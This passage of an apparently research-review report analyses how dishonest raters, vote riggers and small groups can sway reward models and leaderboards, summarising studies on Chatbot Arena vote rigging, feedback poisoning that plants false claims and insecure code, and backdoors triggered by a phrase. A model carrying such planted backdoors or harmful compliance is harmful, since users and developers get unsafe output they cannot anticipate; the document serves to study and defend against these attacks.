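Differential privacy limits the effect of any one person's data, which also makes it harder for a group to influence the model. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested a common version that caps each training example's effect on a model update and then adds random noise. They trained classifiers on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs of objects and bank-marketing records. In all four cases, stronger privacy increased the group size needed for near-perfect success.

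The strictest setting Solanki and colleagues tested had a privacy parameter ε of 1. At that level, the earlier limit on a liar's gain, exp(ε) − 1, is larger than the whole scale even for one person, so it gives no guarantee about groups. The limit therefore can't fully explain the added resistance in the experiments. The method also made the classifiers less accurate, and the researchers conclude that a company couldn't use it to block a sizeable group without making its own model uncompetitive.

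Privacy can also help the group's members. Solanki and colleagues use a simple economic model to weigh the cost of mobilising more people against the risk that the data expose participants. With strong privacy, the group has to be larger but each member is safer, so a group may prefer an intermediate level of privacy to none.

All of these experiments used classifiers. None trained a reward model on people's preferences or used one to train a chatbot, so percentages such as 0.25% and 5% don't carry over to RLHF. There is some reason to expect similar effects, because a Bradley–Terry reward model is a kind of classifier that predicts which of two answers a rater will choose. But the KL penalty and the strength of the later optimisation also determine how much a distorted reward changes the finished model.

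### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated what dishonest voters could do to this ranking. The simulation used a public record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and did not interfere with the live site.

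The simulations treated 90% of the record, roughly 1.5 million votes, as existing votes and added 20,000 new ones, about 1.3% of the total. The researchers tried to promote several models using two types of strategy. Manipulating only the comparisons in which the chosen model appeared raised it by an average of four places, while manipulating every comparison raised it by about ten.

The difference arises because any one model seldom appears in a comparison. If the site picks pairs at random from 129 models, only about 310 of the 20,000 comparisons include the chosen one. The other votes can still change its rank, because the site calculates all the scores together. In one test the chosen model rose five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new comparisons. In the earlier example, the false judgement of C over B helped A for the same reason.

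These figures are for dishonest voters who can tell which models they are comparing. When they could identify the models in only half of the comparisons, the broader strategies still gained four to six places, while the narrower ones gained three at most. When up to 100,000 honest votes were added at the same time, the broader strategies' gains fell by no more than about one place. Min and colleagues also note that checking individual users for unusual behaviour is less effective against voters with several accounts.

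Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard, so the simulated votes changed the models' positions but not how any model behaves. When several models have similar scores, a tiny shift in score can change a model's position, so a rise of ten places is weak evidence of how far a reward model would move. But the simulations show that a little over 1% of the votes can noticeably distort a Bradley–Terry fit to more than a million comparisons, including the scores of models that don't appear in those votes.

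## When a few raters carry most of the weight

In a pool of 10,000 raters, each person has a 0.01% share only if everyone counts equally. Standard training gives each judgement equal weight, so someone who gives a thousand judgements has a thousand times the weight of someone who gives one. A rater's influence share, w, is the fraction of the total weight that their reports carry, and it replaces 1/n in the earlier results. If a rater wants a mean of 3 and everyone else reports 6, reporting 0 instead of 3 moves the mean 3w closer to 3, as long as w is at most one half. The limit on a rater's influence over a regularised reward model becomes proportional to βw instead of β/n. Adding raters therefore protects the model against a particular person only if it reduces that person's share.

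### The effective number of raters

One number summarises how evenly a pool divides its weight:

effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of the squared influence shares).

If all shares are equal, the sum is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so the effective number is n. The effective number falls towards 1 as one person's share approaches 100%. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index, and the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) uses it to measure how far a few large firms dominate an economy.

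If one rater supplies half the judgements and 1,000 others split the rest equally, each of the others has a 0.05% share. The sum of the squared shares is 0.5² + 1,000 × 0.0005² = 0.25025, so the effective number of raters is just under four, although 1,001 people took part. A judgement picked at random is equally likely to come from the rater with the 50% share or from one of those with a 0.05% share. The rater's share therefore averages about 25%, which is the share each rater would have if four contributed equally.

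The effective number also determines how well raters' personal quirks average out. If the quirks are independent and equally strong, they distort a weighted mean in this pool about as much as in a pool of four equal raters. But the number describes only the pool as a whole. In the example with the mean, the dominant rater would gain 1.5 points by misreporting, while any of the other 1,000 would gain only 0.0015, so it helps to know the largest share too. If that share is w, the effective number always lies between 1/w and 1/w², or between two and four here.

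Unequal weight can also reduce the influence of raters who make few comparisons. Suppose developers release whichever of two versions of a model wins more comparisons. A hundred raters make 50 comparisons each, and 5,000 make one each. Each rater has a favourite version, set as if by a separate coin flip, and picks it every time. The effective number of raters is about 390. A prolific rater decides the result about 8% of the time and an occasional one about 0.16% of the time. If all 5,100 had equal weight, each would decide it about 1.1% of the time.

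### How heavy tails weaken large pools

A larger pool may also contain more prolific raters, which makes the largest share fall more slowly. How much more slowly depends on the tail of the distribution, or how common very large contributions are. The Pareto law is a standard model for heavy-tailed quantities. Under it, the probability that a rater contributes more than x times the minimum is 1/x^a, so a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail.

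Among n raters, the expected number who exceed x times the minimum is n/x^a. This equals one when x is n^(1/a), which is therefore the typical size of the largest contribution. If a is above 1, the average contribution is a/(a − 1) times the minimum, and the total is about n times that. Dividing the largest contribution by the total gives

largest share ≈ ((a − 1)/a) × n^(1/a − 1).

For n = 10,000, this share is about 0.14% if a is 3 and 1.5% if a is 1.5. When a is 1.5, the share is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so a pool a thousand times larger reduces it only tenfold.

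If a is below 1, the largest share doesn't fall to zero. The second-largest contribution is typically about (n/2)^(1/a), the third about (n/3)^(1/a), and so on. With a at 0.5, the three largest contributions are about n², n²/4 and n²/9. All the contributions add up to about 1.64n², so the most prolific rater supplies around 60% of the total, however many others join.

Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail*, collects the theorems behind these estimates. George O'Brien proved in 1980 that the largest share goes to zero exactly when the average contribution is finite. In 1981 Nicholas Bingham and Jozef Teugels showed that when a is between 0 and 1, the largest share approaches a random fraction that doesn't shrink as the pool grows. Their result implies that this fraction averages at least 1 − a. Peter Downey and Paul Wright proved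 in 2007 that when a is above 1, the average largest share in a big pool is close to the average largest contribution divided by the average total. For a = 1.5 and 10,000 raters, this is roughly 4%, well above the typical 1.5%, because in an occasional pool one rater contributes far more than usual.

| Contributions | Typical largest share, n = 10,000 | Typical largest share, n = 1,000,000 | Effective number, n = 1,000,000 |
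|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.14% | 0.007% | about 750,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% | about 20,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1 | 11% | 7% | about 70 |
| Pareto, a = 0.5 | about 60% | about 60% | about 2 |

The figures for a = 1 come from an argument about firms. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that when firm sizes have a heavy tail, one company's good or bad year can affect a national economy even if it has millions of companies. Economists had previously reasoned that independent ups and downs would cancel out. At a = 1, which is close to the measured exponent for American firms, the largest firm's share falls only as 1/ln(n). In a simulated economy of a million firms whose output typically varies by 12% a year, independent shocks move the total by about 1.4%, compared with 0.012% if all firms were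 the same size. Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's growth. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) also finds, in a simulation, that swings in the total shrink more slowly than 1/√n when firm sizes have a heavy tail.

A larger share of the weight can greatly increase the effect of a rater's lie. In the earlier example, the supporter of A who falsely ranks B below C now gives A a lead of about 2w instead of 2/n. At β = 50, a liar with a 1.5% share raises the proportion of the trained model's answers that are A from 50% to about 82%. A liar with an equal share in a pool of 10,000 raises it to only 50.25%.

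A Pareto law can't hold indefinitely for people, because one person can judge only so many answers in a day. Once the most prolific raters reach that limit, their shares shrink as 1/n again as the pool grows. The limit doesn't apply to someone who automates the work or leads a team under one account.

### How unequal real pools have been

Some of the best-documented pools were very unequal. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. According to *WebGPT* (2021), 56 contractors supplied its human data, and the top five gave about half of it. Those five averaged about 10% each, while an equal split among all 56 would have been 1.8% each. These figures don't give the exact effective number, but they set an upper limit. The sum of squared shares is smallest if the top five gave equal amounts and the other 51 split the rest equally, which gives 5 × 0.1²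 + 51 × (0.5/51)², or about 0.055. The effective number was therefore at most about 18.

Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless answers came from a similarly small group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied about 80% of the data. Their shares averaged 4%, so the effective number of raters was at most about 31, no matter how many people supplied the rest. The datasets eventually held about 160,000 comparisons, and training gave each the same weight.

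Besides choosing between answers, these workers wrote the messages that the model responded to, so they largely decided which topics the data covered. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether they picked the same answers as its staff. It later found that crowdworkers and its researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. This doesn't suggest that anyone misreported, but a few workers with an unusual view could have shifted the result noticeably.

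Volunteers in an open project can decide how much weight to have. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe one such project in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, where more than 13,500 people wrote and rated chatbot conversations. They gave 461,292 quality ratings, an average of about 34 each, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. The project awarded points for completed tasks and published daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards, which probably encouraged the keenest volunteers to do more. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data likely over-represent these users' values and interests, and that some users may have automated their contributions.

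Volunteers with strong views about how a chatbot should behave have a reason to rate more answers, even if they rate them all honestly. So the people who contribute the most ratings to an open project may well be those who would gain the most from misreporting.

The pattern is common in other collections of human judgements, but not universal. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) counted how many examples each person labelled in eight language datasets. In four, a small group labelled most of the examples. In another, everyone labelled a similar number. In the other three, a handful of people each labelled practically the whole dataset, so the shares were roughly equal but n was tiny.

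Contributions are also concentrated in much larger public systems. On the social network X, volunteers write and rate short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) covers four years of this system, in which 227,702 people wrote roughly 1.6 million notes, an average of seven each. A small group wrote a large share of the notes, and the ratings were similarly concentrated. People give these ratings voluntarily and in very uneven amounts, as ChatGPT users may do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, although the ratings on X don't train a chatbot.

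Newer preference datasets often record who gave each judgement, so anyone with the data can calculate each rater's share. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 people judged 10,461 comparisons. Each comparison received four judgements, two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers. If all 227 people had contributed equally, each would have supplied 0.44% of the judgements, and the effective number of raters would be 227, its maximum.

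Unequal contributions matter only if prolific raters judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checked this on a small scale by averaging one of its measurements over 44 cases in two ways, weighting each case equally and then each rater equally. The results differed by less than one point in every category. This is reassuring about honest raters in one small sample, but it provides little evidence about what a prolific rater could do by misreporting.

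The WebGPT and Anthropic figures are several years old. The firms that now manage raters for the labs can spread the work more evenly, or concentrate it by giving their best raters the most work.

### How developers create unequal weight

Even if everyone gives the same number of judgements, developers may give some raters more weight. Suppose a pool has 10,000 raters, and the developers count the judgements of 1,000 trusted raters ten times. Each trusted rater's share is then 0.053% instead of 0.01%, and the effective number of raters falls to about 3,300. This weighting may well improve accuracy if the trusted raters make fewer mistakes, but each of them could also gain more than five times as much by misreporting.

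Filtering is the extreme case, in which the weight of some raters drops to zero. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for ordinary chatbot users, who may click without reading. Their system shows a user two answers from different models, A and B, where A is usually better. If people who read carefully choose A with an average probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

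1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

A user with η = 1 judges as carefully as the population the model assumes, and a user with η = 0 chooses at random. The method estimates η from each user's record and keeps only the judgements of users whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. If 2,000 of 10,000 equally active users pass, each remaining user's share of the judgements rises from 0.01% to 0.05%.

A filter like this can also discount careful users whose tastes differ from the majority's. Suppose μ is 60% and such a user chooses A only 40% of the time. Since η can't be negative in this model, the best estimate of that user's η is zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. Luck can also distort the estimate when a user has made few comparisons. Over 25 comparisons, someone flipping a coin will choose A at least 15 times, or 60%, about one time in five.

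The filter was designed to catch inattention, so it may miss a strategic rater who pays close attention. Such a rater could choose A consistently on questions they don't care about to raise their estimated attentiveness. That would keep their judgements in the data, including any false ones on the questions they do care about.

Data-quality rules can also change how much of the data each rater supplies. Anthropic's interface let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer. The company discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and ignored the strength of the rest. Workers who never chose the weakest level therefore had all their comparisons kept, while more hesitant workers lost some. Pay has a similar effect. Workers on Mechanical Turk, whom Anthropic paid by the task, produced data much faster than those it could pay by the hour on another platform, and they supplied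 about 80% of the datasets.

A rater's weight can also depend on which questions they answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe training data as a distribution over pairs of raters and questions, so a rater's share can vary from one question to the next. Someone who provides 0.1% of the data overall may provide a far larger share within a single subject. Developers can also make weights more unequal by how they select a subset of the data. To train on part of MultiPref, *ResponseRank* takes raters in random order and adds all of each rater's comparisons until it has enough, because its method needs several judgements from the same person. A tenth of the data then comes from about 23 of the 227 raters if they contributed similar amounts, whereas a tenth of the comparisons drawn at random would include most of the raters.

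### Close margins and single reports

A single report can sometimes change an outcome in a very large dataset, even when no rater supplied an unusual share of the data. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place in a ranking. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

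| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers that use web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

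Huang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. Their search can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower in some rows.

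Surprising results have the most effect. Removing a vote changes a model's score roughly in proportion to the difference between the actual result and its predicted probability. If a leading model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win counts for 0.05 and a loss for 0.95, 19 times as much. Both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets in which a user preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to that of one of the two leaders.

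Even so, two votes can change the order only if the leaders are almost tied. Suppose a model appears in 4,000 comparisons, and its chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing averages 0.2. Losing a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning then shifts its score by about 0.95/(4,000 × 0.2), or 0.0012, so removing two such losses can close a gap of 0.0024. A leader ahead by that much would be expected to win 50.06% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up. The random error in such a score is about 0.035, about 15 times the gap, so the order of the two models is practically no evidence of which is better.

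Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by widening the margin. When they left out all comparisons involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes, rather than two, to change which model came first. When they left out the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. Using confidence intervals, which allow for random error, made the ranking less sensitive, but 29 votes were still enough to change which models shared first place.

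The raters who cast these decisive votes couldn't have known how small the final gap would be, so their expected gain from misreporting would still have been tiny. Votes chosen at random matter much less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same 97% of the time. In all the other rankings, removing a random 1% never changed first place.

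The random removals also give a rough idea of how much a prolific rater could affect the ranking. Removing a random 1% of the votes is like losing one person who cast 575 votes and whose opinions were typical of the group. On Chatbot Arena, losing such a person would have changed which model came first almost a quarter of the time, even if they weren't trying to influence the ranking. Someone who cast as many votes and wanted a particular leading model to win could have considerably more influence.

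A model trained with a moderate KL penalty is less sensitive to small changes in reward than a ranking is. At β = 10, a shift of 0.0024 in the reward changes the odds between two answers by only 2.4%. The danger is greater when developers use votes to choose which of several trained versions to release. If the versions have nearly equal support, a wrong choice does the average user little harm, but it may matter a great deal to a rater who cares about a particular difference between them.

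Changing the leader of MT-bench takes 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, which makes this ranking look far more robust than the others. Its 80 questions were written to separate strong models from weak ones, and it compares only six models. But only 58 people supplied the votes, an average of 58 each, so two average judges together cast more than 92.

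## Specialist pools and rarely rated subjects

A large workforce doesn't protect against strategic misreporting on a subject that only a few raters judge. Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, and five of them judge all the answers about cardiology. If all raters do the same amount of work, each of the five supplies 0.1% of all judgements but 20% of those about cardiology. These five form a specialist pool, the few raters qualified or assigned to judge one subject, so the number of raters (n) for cardiology is 5 rather than 1,000.

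A single rater's lie has far more effect in a pool of five than in a pool of 1,000. If one of five raters thinks an answer deserves 3 and the other four report 6, reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 5.4 to 4.8. In a pool of 1,000, the same lie lowers the mean by 0.003. Pool size also matters when developers keep whichever of two answers the majority chooses. If the other raters vote by coin flip, one rater decides the result 37.5% of the time in a pool of five, but only 2.5% of the time in a pool of about 1,000.

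Hiring 9,000 more raters doesn't change these figures unless some of them judge cardiology. Developers may even shrink the pool for a given subject as they hire, by matching raters to subjects more finely. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional annotators and assigned prompts to them partly by expertise. If 29 people divided ten subjects evenly, each subject would have about three raters.

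### One judgement per comparison

Specialists could still correct one another if they judged the same answers, but in many datasets they don't. MultiPref has four judgements of every comparison, but *ResponseRank* trains on only one of the four, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judges per comparison and reports that many open datasets were unsuitable, for instance because each annotator rates a unique subset of the responses.

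Ordinary users are an extreme case, because they judge replies to their own prompts. Cai and Li point out that these prompts may cover topics hired annotators don't know, which makes the users the best available judges. But a platform can't choose what its users ask, so it can't test them with questions whose answers it already knows. It also can't require them to judge the same replies twice.

An AI judge could give a second opinion, but it may lack the user's knowledge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without a user's feedback. When the model could make a correction only because of the feedback, AI judges often preferred the uncorrected answer.

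With one judgement per comparison, raters offset one another only through the reward model, which applies what it learns from one prompt to similar prompts. A standard statistical formula gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose k raters each give one score on cardiology, and the model combines their average with the pattern it has learned from other subjects. The most accurate combination is

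(k × average of the cardiology raters + λ × pattern from other subjects) / (k + λ).

λ is the variance between raters within a subject divided by the variance between subjects. It is large when subjects are similar, so that evidence from other subjects is a good guide, and close to zero when cardiology is very different from the rest. Each cardiology rater has a weight of 1/(k + λ).

| Cardiology raters (k) | Weight of each if λ = 0 | If λ = 5 | If λ = 95 |
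|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.7% | 0.95% |
| 50 | 2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The formula doesn't include the number of raters working on other subjects. Adding more of them makes the general pattern more exact, but it doesn't make cardiology more like those subjects. These raters can offset a cardiologist who rewards rudeness, because people judge rudeness in every subject, but not one who misjudges the dose of a heart drug.

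The earlier limit of 2/(nΛ) on how far one rater can move a regularised reward model still holds for specialist subjects, and it shrinks as n grows. But if the specialist pool stays the same size, the penalty reduces the influence of every specialist, including the honest ones. Suppose one parameter of the reward model matters only for cardiology, and five of n raters judge cardiology. Together they can't move that parameter further than 5/(nΛ) from zero. With Λ at 0.01, this is 0.5 for 1,000 raters and 0.05 for 10,000. A developer who wants the model to keep learning from its cardiologists has to weaken the penalty as the workforce grows, which restores the influence of each of the five.

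Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much real reward models depend on individual people's judgements. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, leaving out whole users at a time, so that each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They then compared how well the model predicted the user's choice when that comparison was in its training data and when it wasn't. Their two datasets were PRISM, with about 1,400 users and 57,900 comparisons, and a part of Community Alignment with about 770 users and 137,000 comparisons.

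The models predicted most choices well even when they hadn't trained on them, so other people's judgements already supported the same predictions. They predicted a few choices well only after training on those very comparisons. In the Community Alignment data, predictions were much worse for unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. A false judgement from someone in such a group would probably influence the model more, because the model has learned little from others that applies to that group. But Verhoeven and colleagues didn't study misreporting, and their main reward models had only about a billion parameters.

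### How large expert pools are

Most published statistics on expert raters come from evaluation data, which developers use to test a model, rather than from training data. Misreporting in an evaluation doesn't change the model directly, but it can matter if developers use the scores to decide which version to release.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties helped to build HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions. That is only about ten physicians per specialty on average. The test contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for scoring the answers.

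*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Two physicians typically judged each case. Family medicine had 6,011 cases and vascular surgery only 44. At the dataset's average rate, 44 cases would have about 90 judgements, while the average physician gave 327. Two physicians could therefore have judged every vascular surgery case in a fraction of the time they spent on the project.

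Other tests rely on even fewer people. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) used three general practitioners, each with four or five years of clinical experience, and settled uncertain cases by majority vote. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the firm Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour, but finding people with the right knowledge was still a key difficulty. Some test developers do pay for several opinions. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example in a newer OpenAI test.

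Experts' judgements also go into training. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in 30 areas during the previous two years, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". The total later passed 700,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. If each physician had worked in one area and the work had been divided evenly, each area would have had about nine physicians, each reviewing about 2,300 outputs. The real division may be much less even. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give numbers for each area or explain how the feedback entered training, so outsiders can't calculate any physician's influence share.

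Developers publish even less about the lawyers, scientists and programmers who judge answers for them. Only some of the 227 raters for MultiPref, an open dataset, were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

A developer can also get more ratings from a small pool of experts by training a model to imitate them. In *MedGUIDE* (2025), six medical experts scored 500 multiple-choice questions, and a reward model trained on those scores then rated another 15,500. If the experts shared the work equally, each supplied a sixth of the human scores behind all 16,000 ratings. The questions were for a test, but the same approach would work for training data. The added ratings don't reduce any expert's share of the influence.

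### What specialists stand to gain and lose

Specialists may care more than other raters about how a model handles their subject, because their profession has a stake in the answers. Becker's *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians* reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that many of the physicians who helped develop its health features work for hospitals or health systems. How often ChatGPT's answers refer people to a doctor could affect those employers.

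Such interests are hard to separate from good judgement. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin injections. An answer in this conversation can earn 22 points, four of them for advising her to consult a healthcare provider about the dose. This advice brings doctors work, but it is also sound, so a physician who rewards it may be thinking only of the patient.

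Specialists may also share a school of thought, for instance about when to operate and when to prescribe drugs. Their honest judgements then lean the same way, and recruiting more people from the same school does little to correct this. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters is only as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ at 0.5, five cardiologists are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

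On the other hand, a specialist has more to lose by being caught. Someone who earns $250 an hour risks losing well-paid work, and a doctor also risks their professional reputation. But the loss has to be large to outweigh the gain from lying. In the example with the mean, one of five cardiologists gains 0.6 points by lying, 200 times as much as one of 1,000 raters, so it takes a loss 200 times as large to keep the cardiologist honest.

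The risk of exposure also depends on whether anyone can recognise a lie. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They rarely disagreed about clearly good answers, but did so in 38.5% of cases where average approval was below one half. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so few can have been much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues overall. This is some evidence against widespread distortion, but it doesn't rule out occasional lies on chosen questions.

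Suppose a physician gives 327 judgements, each alongside one colleague, and they disagree 22.5% of the time. That makes about 74 disagreements, and chance typically moves the number up or down by about eight. If the physician then reverses 16 judgements on contested cases, where honest colleagues disagree 38.5% of the time, the expected total rises only to about 77, because some of these lies create a disagreement and others remove one. Nobody could detect the lies from that total, even though they might be enough to change how a model handles one disputed treatment.

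Agreement is no better as a test of honesty. The three doctors in *Med-RewardBench* agreed completely on most of the qualities they judged, as competent people with similar training usually would. If five cardiologists contradict the general raters on a point of cardiology, they most likely know more. A developer that treated every such group as a coalition would lose the knowledge it was paying for. It would learn more by asking specialists who have no contact with the five and work under different incentives, perhaps in another country, or by comparing the judgements with clinical trial results.

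*Cheems* had two annotators judge each prompt independently and required 90% agreement between them. They discussed discrepancies using written guidelines rather than personal judgement, and the hardest cases went to managers and finally to the developers. This makes it difficult for one annotator to introduce a false judgement. But if both annotators want the same false result, there is no discrepancy to discuss, and only the project's separate quality reviews could catch the misreporting.

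### A few hundred votes on an unfamiliar subject

A subject can also have few raters because hardly anyone has asked about it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user with no special access could exploit this. The user could write prompts and vote the model's replies up or down, but couldn't write the replies. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted something false or harmful, and the rest stood in for ordinary feedback.

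The votes changed the model's factual claims and code as well as its style. Given two statements about an invented animal, the model chose the one that treated the animal as real 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. After training, the model also chose insecure code over secure code in 53% of questions that offered both, and wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities could have missed the problem.

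Hillel and colleagues then varied the number of false and ordinary examples in the financial-news experiment. A hundred false votes were enough for a statistically significant effect. Even when 100 false votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of false votes mattered much more than their share of the total. The researchers suggest that false votes on one subject all push the model in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects is "largely orthogonal" and so does little to counteract them.

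Such votes have the same influence whether they are misreports or honest votes from people who want the model to repeat the claim.

Instead of the standard training method in this report, the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the language model directly on up- and down-votes without a separate reward model. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it directly on pairs of answers. They describe the DPO results as comparable, but the figures are much lower, at 11% for questions with two options and 5% for open-ended ones. The attack may therefore depend heavily on the training method.

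The effects were also weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Except in the programming tasks, it generally went back to what it had learned before the votes, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false content in 16% of its answers. The experiments used two open models with about seven billion parameters each, and the ordinary feedback came from a public dataset, not from real users. A commercial developer may filter its votes or limit how many it takes from one account, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test such safeguards.

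### When 250 documents are enough

A larger study found a similar pattern in pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of text before anyone rates its answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether a saboteur needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents.

Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data. These documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise behave normally. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016%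 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model trains on examples of good answers. They taught models to comply with harmful requests only when a certain phrase appeared. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments tested sabotage, not misreporting, and none of them used people's preferences between answers. The behaviour in the pretraining experiments was simple and easy to measure, and Anthropic notes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to corrupted data varied with a model's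 size and how far its training had progressed. However, it measured damage to performance on ordinary text, not the response to a special phrase.

In a later study of preference data, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that false preferences in about 2% of the data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained with DPO. When they used a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, even 5% had little effect unless they had also corrupted an earlier stage of training. This suggests that standard RLHF may be harder to manipulate than direct methods such as DPO. But they report shares of the data, which don't show how the number of false judgements needed changes as a dataset grows. *LLM Hypnosis* comes closer to answering that question, though on a much smaller scale than the pretraining study.

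### Why raters elsewhere don't dilute a specialist

The same mechanism probably explains much of these experimental results. Clean text contains almost no evidence about what should follow a phrase that appears only in the corrupted documents, and ordinary feedback contains almost none about an invented animal. Adding more of either makes the false evidence a smaller share of the total without contradicting it. In Karan and colleagues' formula for collective action, too, a small group succeeds most easily where other people have supplied little data.

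A small example using the Bradley–Terry model shows this. Suppose only five raters judge a comparison between A and B, three of them prefer A, and no other comparison affects the two scores. A's lead is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 5, the trained model gives A 88% of the time. If one rater switches to B, A's share falls to 12%, however many judgements the developer has collected on other comparisons. If 1,000 people had judged this comparison and 600 preferred A, a single switch would have lowered A's share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

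A cardiologist who lies is in a weaker position than the saboteurs in the pretraining study, because honest colleagues usually judge the same subject. In a pool of five cardiologists, the other four limit the damage more than any number of raters in other fields. But they may not help if the lie is about a condition that only the liar ever sees.

The model's earlier training is another source of evidence, which probably explains why the invented animal seldom appeared in free answers, since nothing in the earlier training data supported the claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to teach a model a new concept that contradicts its existing knowledge than to shift it between behaviours it has already learned, such as writing secure and insecure code. Many disputes among specialists are between positions a model has already learned. A model trained on the medical literature has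 learned the case for surgery and the case for drugs, so a few judgements may be enough to shift it from one to the other.

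## Training and payment rules designed for strategic raters

Developers who can't recruit more raters can still change how training combines the raters' judgements, or how they pay for them. Some rules make lying nearly useless even in a pool of five raters. The drawback is usually that these rules discard information about how strongly raters feel.

### How one rater can defeat a thousand

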